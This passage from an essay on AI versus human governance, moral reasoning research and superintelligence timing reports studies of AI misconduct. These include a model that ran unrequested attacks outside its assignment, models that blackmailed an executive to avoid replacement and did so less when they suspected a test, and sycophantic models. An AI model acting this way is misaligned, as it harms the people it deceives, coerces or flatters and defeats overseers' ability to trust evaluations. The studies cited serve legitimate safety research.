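A UK government test suggests that the problem may grow as models become more capable. The AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulation with the model's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of runs, it completed an attack that nobody had requested on targets outside its assignment, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). The older model may have tried as often and failed more, so these figures don't prove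 that the newer one was more inclined to attack outside its assignment.

### Whether the comparison is fair

It is hard to say whether people or AI systems would rule better, because the evidence about them differs. A student who takes 50 extra points can spend the money those points are worth, but a model's "salary" is only a number in a conversation. The model might behave differently if the reward could bring it something, such as more computing power or protection from being replaced.

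Models may also behave better because they suspect a test. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025) placed 16 models in a fictional company that planned to replace them. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed an executive in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. In a further experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed 55% of the time when it wrote that it believed the situation was real, but only 6.5% of the time when it wrote that it was probably being tested. The scenario left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, so these rates don't predict ordinary conduct. But the difference between them suggests that models will look safer than they are in tests they can recognise. People also behave better when observed, but students in an experiment usually can't tell which of the experimenter's questions matters.

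Each student was also a different person, so the results describe a population, whereas a hundred runs of one model are closer to a hundred decisions by one person. If a single model took power, that model's behavior would matter, and the average over twelve models would be almost useless. The same applies to a human dictator, but historians can study centuries of dictators, while each generation of AI models lasts only months.

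The human record is also incomplete, because no tyrant has yet had machines in place of soldiers and officials. Nobody knows how a person would behave with that much freedom. Security might make some rulers milder, as Russell hoped, but in the student experiments, leaders who were safe from any punishment still took more when they could.

### Evidence that would favour each side

Davidson's view would gain support if newer AI models exceeded their authority less often even as they were given more of it, in real work that they had no reason to think was a test. The support would be stronger if this held when a model could gain by breaking the rules and nobody seemed to be watching. Researchers could get even better evidence by giving people and AI systems the same modest budget to manage for the same organisation, with the same opportunities for private gain, and comparing how often each group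 took them.

The case for keeping humans in charge would be stronger if more capable models tried to exceed their limits more often, rather than just succeeding more often when they tried. It would also be stronger if people appointed by lot to real offices mostly used them well. That would suggest that the larger problem with human rule is how leaders are selected, and that better ways of choosing them could make it much safer. If people chosen by lot behaved nearly as badly as autocrats when given comparable freedom, careful selection would be much less of a safeguard, and Davidson's low opinion of human takeover would seem right no matter who took over.

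A useful test for both people and AI systems would be whether they give power back. An AI system could run a small public service for a year and then hand it over to a successor, despite having evidence that the successor was worse. If a model did this without resistance in all 300 trials, we could be 95% confident that it would refuse less than about 1% of the time in similar conditions. But a power-seeking model that was waiting for a better opportunity would also hand over a small public service every time.

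## Whether intelligence, reflection and time improve judgement and values

Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people somewhat cleverer than Einstein would notice when they were fooling themselves. Dai doubts this and puts more hope in slow correction. Research on ordinary people gives some evidence about both hopes, but none of it covers anyone cleverer than people alive today.

### Intelligence and cooperation

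In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019), Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos present some of the best evidence that intelligence helps people cooperate. They gave university students an intelligence test and, two days later, put higher and lower scorers in separate sessions without telling them why. In the main experiment, pairs played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with a 75% chance of another round after each one. In each round, players earned 48 points each if both cooperated and 25 each if both betrayed. If only one betrayed, that player got 50 and the other got 12.

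Betraying a cooperative partner therefore gains 2 points at once but loses 23 in every later round if the partner stops cooperating. On average three more rounds follow, so the expected loss is then much larger than the gain. Both groups cooperated about equally often at first. Cooperation then rose to 80–90% among the higher scorers but stayed at about 40% among the lower scorers. Proto and colleagues attribute much of the gap to lower scorers betraying partners just after both had cooperated. Higher scorers punished betrayal at least as reliably as lower scorers did, which may have taught their partners to cooperate.

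Intelligence seems to have helped students keep to a plan that was in their own long-term interest, rather than simply making them kinder. The higher scorers were no more likely than the lower scorers to say that they cooperated because it was right. When the chance of another round fell to 50%, cooperation was low in nearly every session. Cooperation is riskier in these shorter games. Cooperating until betrayed does better than always betraying only if at least 38% of partners also cooperate until betrayed, compared with 16% in the longer games. In games with no short-term temptation, the two groups coordinated about equally well.

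Mixed sessions somewhat support the hope that a few abler people would help everyone else. A student of a given intelligence earned about 3 points more per round in a mixed session than in a low-scoring one. But the students didn't know one another's scores. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found that revealing scores reduced cooperation, because abler players trusted less able partners less. In another game, abler players tried to force the outcome they liked best. Enhanced people would probably know who was enhanced, so their relations with everyone else might be more like those in the second study than the first.

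These results suggest that smarter leaders would do better at trade agreements and arms treaties, where countries deal with one another for decades. They are less relevant to a race to build superintelligence, because the winner might never need the loser's cooperation again.

### Intelligence and bias towards one's own side

Myside bias is the tendency to judge evidence by whether it supports what one already believes or wants. In 2013 the psychologists Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak reviewed research on this bias, much of it their own, and found that it had almost no link with intelligence. In one experiment, students read that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill people in the other vehicle in a crash. About 78% thought the United States should ban it. Other students read the same facts about an American car, the Ford Explorer, and only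 51% thought Germany should ban it. The more intelligent half of the students were just as biased as the rest. In another study, the researchers found myside bias on 15 policy questions, and the more intelligent students were no less biased on any of them.

More intelligent people are better at setting a belief aside once they know they should, but intelligence doesn't seem to make them notice for themselves that they should. Suppose a test asks whether "cigarettes are good for the health" follows from the premises that everything people smoke is good for the health and that people smoke cigarettes. It does follow, and more intelligent people are better at ignoring what they know about smoking if the instructions say to assume that the premises are true. According to BPS's *What intelligence tests miss*, several other classic biases are also largely independent of intelligence among students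 when each student sees only one version of a question and so can't spot the inconsistency.

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, found more political bias among people who were better with numbers. *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, which he wrote with Peters, describes an experiment in which American adults read a table of results from a trial of a skin cream. Among people who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Among those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. Only 75% of the cream's users improved, compared with 84% of the others, but the cream looks good at first because 223 is the biggest number. People who were good with numbers were more likely to notice that the cream's users did worse. Other participants saw the same figures presented as the results of a ban on carrying guns, and their answers split along political lines. Among less numerate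 people, those whose politics fitted the correct answer were 25 percentage points more likely to find it. Among the most numerate, the difference was 45 points. Kahan's explanation is that people who are good with numbers check the figures carefully only when the obvious answer is unwelcome.

Later studies mostly found the bias but not the larger effect among numerate people. In *Interpreting politically-charged numerical information*, participants did better when the right answer suited their politics, but this didn't depend on numerical skill, and more numerate people were more accurate whichever side the answer favoured. *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* found similar results using questions about immigration, though its 746 participants were considerably fewer than planned. *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* also found motivated reasoning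 but not Kahan's effect. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists several more studies that failed to find the effect, including one from 2023 designed to answer complaints about the earlier ones.

Kahan and Peters repeated the experiment in 2017 with a new sample and got the same result. Kahan also objects, in emails published in Gelman's *Dan Kahan tells this story* (2018), that one supposed failure to replicate had a different number of participants and a different spread of ability and ideology. This is a fair objection to a single study, but it becomes less convincing as the null results accumulate. The evidence suggests that greater ability does little to protect people from partisan reasoning, and probably doesn't make it worse.

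### Beyond the tested range

This gives us less reason to hope that people more intelligent than Einstein would catch their own rationalizations. Einstein failed to catch one in 1917, when he assumed that the universe stayed the same size and added a term to his equations to make them fit. He therefore missed the chance to predict that it expands.

Suppose the correlation between intelligence and freedom from myside bias were 0.1 in the whole population, which is higher than several of these studies found among students. We would then expect someone with an IQ of 175, five standard deviations above average, to be half a standard deviation less biased than average. About three in ten people are at least that unbiased.

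But this calculation assumes that the relationship is linear, and researchers have tested it mainly on university students, who cover only part of the range. The relationship might change at higher levels of ability. Someone who could keep a whole argument in mind at once might see exactly where wishful thinking had replaced a reason. Or they might produce rationalizations so good that nobody, including themselves, could find the flaw. Too few people have that much ability for researchers to test which is true, and nobody has more.

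Yudkowsky and Soares could also choose their researchers for more than intelligence. Habits such as seeking out opposing evidence affect how well people reason and are partly separate from intelligence. If the two were completely unrelated, about one person in 230,000, or 35,000 people worldwide, would both have an IQ above 150 and be in the most open-minded 1%. For problems that such people could solve, finding them might be quicker than waiting for an enhanced generation to grow up. The researchers could also work under rules that prompt them to look for their own bias, since more able people do respond to prompting. This wouldn't help with problems that are too hard for anyone now alive, and Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment is one of them.

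### How ethicists behave

Professional ethicists appear to behave about as well as other academics, although we would expect them to behave better if careful thought about morality improved people. *The Behavior of Ethicists* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) combines 18 measures of their behaviour. Ethics professors voted about as often as other professors. They answered 62% of emails that appeared to come from students, compared with 59% for other philosophers and 58% for professors in other departments. People attending ethics sessions at conferences left as much rubbish behind as people at other sessions. Ethics books were more likely than other philosophy books to be missing from academic libraries. Overall, 20.8% of 8,477 observations of ethicists showed bad behaviour, compared with 21.1% of 9,568 observations of other philosophers.

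Ethicists had stricter opinions about eating meat, with 60% saying that regularly eating the meat of mammals is morally bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors in other fields. But 37% of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, which is not clearly different from the figures for other philosophers (33%) or other professors (45%).

Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason*, treat the results as a challenge to the idea that explicit reasoning can change moral behaviour much. But most of the measures were chosen partly for convenience, and returning library books is a small part of morality. Ethicists may also have started out worse than their colleagues and improved, which a comparison at one moment can't show. And all the comparison groups were professors, who presumably do some reflecting too.

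The gap between opinion and behaviour matters for anyone who hopes that reflection will lead to a good future. If the ethicists are right about meat, reflection improved their judgement but did little to change what they ate. A society could similarly work out what it ought to do with the future and then do something else. But it might find some duties easier to fulfil than an individual does, because it could pass a law instead of relying on each person's willpower.

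### Whether thoughtful people agree

Philosophers who have spent their careers on ethics still disagree about its foundations. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which David Bourget and David Chalmers sent to academic philosophers, 37% accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, 32% towards deontology and 31% towards consequentialism. Some respondents chose more than one. About 62% favoured moral realism, the view that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks, and 26% rejected it.

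They agreed more about particular cases. About 63% would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five, and 13% would not. Only 22% would push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. So people with different theories can often live under the same rules. This may not last if technology creates choices where the theories conflict completely, as in Carlsmith's example of two utilitarians rearranging the galaxies.

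Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill have suggested leaving such questions to the long reflection, which Dai lists among his routes to a good future. People would put off settling space and other irreversible steps, such as creating minds that nobody could later change. Most people could live ordinary, prosperous lives without studying philosophy, as long as the debate stayed open and no group could impose its answer.

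The hard part would be stopping anyone who had finished thinking and wanted to act. Hanson objects that this would take a world government, which might never allow the reflection to end. Whoever set the rules of debate could also influence its result. A society that gave every person a vote, for example, might reach different conclusions from one that gave more weight to experts or to animals and digital minds.

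Even a perfectly run process of reflection would disappoint if people reached different views about what is good. In the essay series *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that very good futures are a narrow target. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), part of the same series, argues that such futures could still be likely. Very few ways of shaping metal produce something that flies, but aeroplanes are common because engineers aimed for them. Similarly, the chance of reaching the best future depends on whether enough people would aim for it.

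In a summary of *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether there will be "widespread, accurate, and motivational" moral convergence, meaning that decision-makers avoid every major moral mistake and want to act on what they know. If moral realism is true, people might discover the moral truth but not care about it, much like ethicists who disapprove of eating meat but still eat it. If moral realism is false, MacAskill and Moorhouse think enough convergence is improbable, because ethics has so many "free parameters". For example, even two people who want as much pleasure as possible would have to agree on exactly what kind of experience is best.

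Small chances of disagreement add up quickly. If two thoughtful societies must each settle ten independent questions and have a 90% chance of agreeing on each, they have about a 35% chance of agreeing on all ten. With a 70% chance of agreeing on each question, the chance of agreeing on all ten is under 3%.

Some disagreements might disappear with more knowledge. *Notes on the possibility of moral progress*, a forum post, suggests that negative and classical utilitarians would agree if they could directly compare the intensity of experiences. It suggests that suffering may seem more important only because the worst human suffering is far more intense than the greatest human happiness. This may be true of some negative utilitarians, but others think that no amount of happiness could make up for torture, so comparing intensities wouldn't change their minds.

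Full agreement may also be unnecessary, since people who want different things can trade. Someone who cares mostly about preserving Earth and someone who wants to fill distant galaxies with happy minds could both get nearly everything they want. Trade helps less when both want the same galaxies for different purposes, because each then gets about half. A *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* raises the possibility of a trade between people who think a great future must stay recognisably human and people who hope for worthy successors. Space is large enough for both, but they would need to agree while each side still had something to offer.

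MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn that deliberate choice may not decide the outcome. The societies that expand fastest could displace more thoughtful ones, false ideas could spread because they are catchy, and an early decision could limit everyone's later choices.

### Whether morality has improved

Dai and Ord take some hope from moral progress. Slavery was legal in much of the world for thousands of years, but no state now recognises a right to own people. Women can vote almost everywhere that men can, and few governments still torture criminals in public.

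People today judge the past by their own values. Even if values changed at random, each generation would see history as progress towards its own values, because its recent ancestors would have agreed with it more than its distant ones. So the fact that the past looks worse the further back one goes is not evidence of progress.

A change in values is better evidence of improvement if it came from arguments that people at the time had reason to accept. Defenders of American slavery relied on false claims about the abilities of Black people, and several Southern states made it a crime to teach slaves to read. From 1836 to 1844 the US House of Representatives refused to discuss petitions against slavery, which suggests that slavery's defenders did not expect to win the argument.

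Abolition also sometimes went against self-interest, which counts against the view that slavery ended simply because machines made it less useful. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that Britain's campaign against the slave trade cost it nearly 2% of national income a year for sixty years. That is the kind of large sacrifice for strangers that Persson and Savulescu think people are bad at making. But this is one country and one cause, and in the twentieth century the Nazi and Soviet governments brought back forced labour on an enormous scale in countries with excellent universities. People now also kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, mostly after short lives on factory farms. If the ethicists who object to this are right, one of the largest moral failures in history developed during the period that people usually cite as evidence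 of moral progress.

The record suggests that morality can improve when victims and critics are able to speak, but unevenly and over centuries. It gives little reason to expect improvement from time alone. A pause under a government that censored its critics might be worse than no pause.

### What waiting costs and gains

If humanity waits to become wiser before building superintelligence, about 170,000 people will die each day in the meantime. A successful superintelligence might be able to cure diseases and reverse ageing. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and tries to calculate how long a delay would be in the interest of people alive now.

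His basic model assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live. After a successful launch, they would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old forever, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only options were to launch now or never, launching would raise average life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below about 97%, since 3% of 1,400 years is roughly 40 years.

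A launch can also wait while researchers make it safer. Let m₀ be the yearly risk of death now (1/40), m₁ the risk after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r the continuous rate at which safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe. Each year of waiting lowers that risk, but some people die before the launch. In Bostrom's formula the two effects balance when the risk of catastrophe has fallen to:

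(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

If the risk is already below the threshold, launching at once is best. The table gives this threshold and the best delay for several starting risks.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Delay from 20% | Delay from 50% | Delay from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
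| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A short wait is enough when safety improves quickly, but if it improves very slowly, most people alive now would die before waiting did them much good. Giving less weight to the distant future makes longer waits worthwhile. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, discounting each later year by 3% raises the best delay from zero to 29 years.

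Bostrom also considers a version in which safety work speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study. In that version, it is often best to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that a badly run pause could push development into military or secret projects, or become permanent.

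The basic model makes short waits look more harmful than they are because it assumes everyone has a 1-in-40 chance of dying each year. At that rate, about 200 million people would die in the first year, more than three times the real number. In reality, most deaths come in old age. With today's death rate, the formula gives a threshold of about 6% instead of 19% when risk falls by 10% a year. Starting from a 20% risk, it would then be worth waiting several years instead of eight months.

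A larger limitation is that the model counts only people alive now; Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations for other work. He argued in 2003 that if future generations count fully, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they make existential catastrophe less likely. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, compared the risk from AI with the other dangers humanity faces while it waits, and was surprised at how easily an AI risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble. That is still far below the risks that are acceptable in Bostrom's model. Binder added that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to take bigger risks than humanity as a whole.

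Bostrom's critics think these omissions make the conclusion dangerous. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls it a case for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. A reader pointed out that the model would also justify a deal that killed 97% of people now so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, which hardly anyone would agree to. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom defended his approach as a study of one part of a more complicated ethics, like one caucus in a "moral parliament". On that reading, the model shows what existing people would lose by waiting, and others have to decide how much that loss should count.

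The model also accounts only for the risk that everyone dies, not for changes in wisdom. If time improved values as well as safety, waiting would be more beneficial than the table indicates. But moral progress has been slow, and under the model, people alive now have little reason to wait for slow improvements. Anyone who wants the centuries of correction that Dai describes would have to ask present people to give up a chance of much longer lives for the sake of people who don't exist yet.

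### Whether AI could supply the wisdom

Good AI advice might make the wait much shorter. There is some evidence that AI can improve people's judgement. In an experiment published in *Science* in 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had about 2,200 Americans talk with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The model mostly responded to each person's own reasons with accurate facts. But a system this persuasive could probably also convince people of false claims.

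Moral advice is harder to check. Danica Dillion and colleagues reported in 2025 that Americans rated GPT-4o's answers to ethical dilemmas as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than those of the philosopher who writes *The New York Times*'s ethics column. If most people are poor judges of moral reasoning, as Dai thinks, these ratings are weak evidence of whether the advice was right.

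People also like agreement. AI developers use "sycophancy" to mean a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did, even when users described deceiving or harming someone. Participants who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to reconcile. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it more. A company that trains its models on user ratings therefore has a reason to make them flatter people. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering, and admitted it had given too much weight to users' immediate reactions. These models are now old, but users' taste for agreement has probably changed less than the models have.

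An AI adviser that supplied intelligent arguments for whatever its user already believed would make myside bias worse. A ruler would be at particular risk, because nobody else would be willing to disagree. Developers can train a model to challenge people instead, but then they have to decide which beliefs it should challenge.

Advice also helps most when the recipient can tell whether it is good. Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave Kenyan small-business owners access to an AI adviser based on GPT-4. On average it made no difference. Owners who had been doing well did about 15% better, while those who had been doing badly did about 8% worse, perhaps because they asked about harder problems. If the same is true of moral and strategic advice, AI would most help people who already have good judgement, and smarter or more reflective humans would still be useful once good AI advisers exist.

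People can judge some AI advice by its track record. If an AI adviser on strategy predicts how a rival government will respond to an offer, its users can see within months whether it was right. They could also compare advisers built by different companies, or have two of them argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. None of these methods directly tests advice about what to value. Researchers could train a model only on texts written before 1700 and see whether it came to oppose slavery when asked to think carefully. If it did, that would be some evidence that its way of reasoning finds moral truths before society does. But the researchers would be judging its answers by the values of their own time. The same model might also reach conclusions they found repugnant, and they would not have the hindsight to tell whether they or the model were right.
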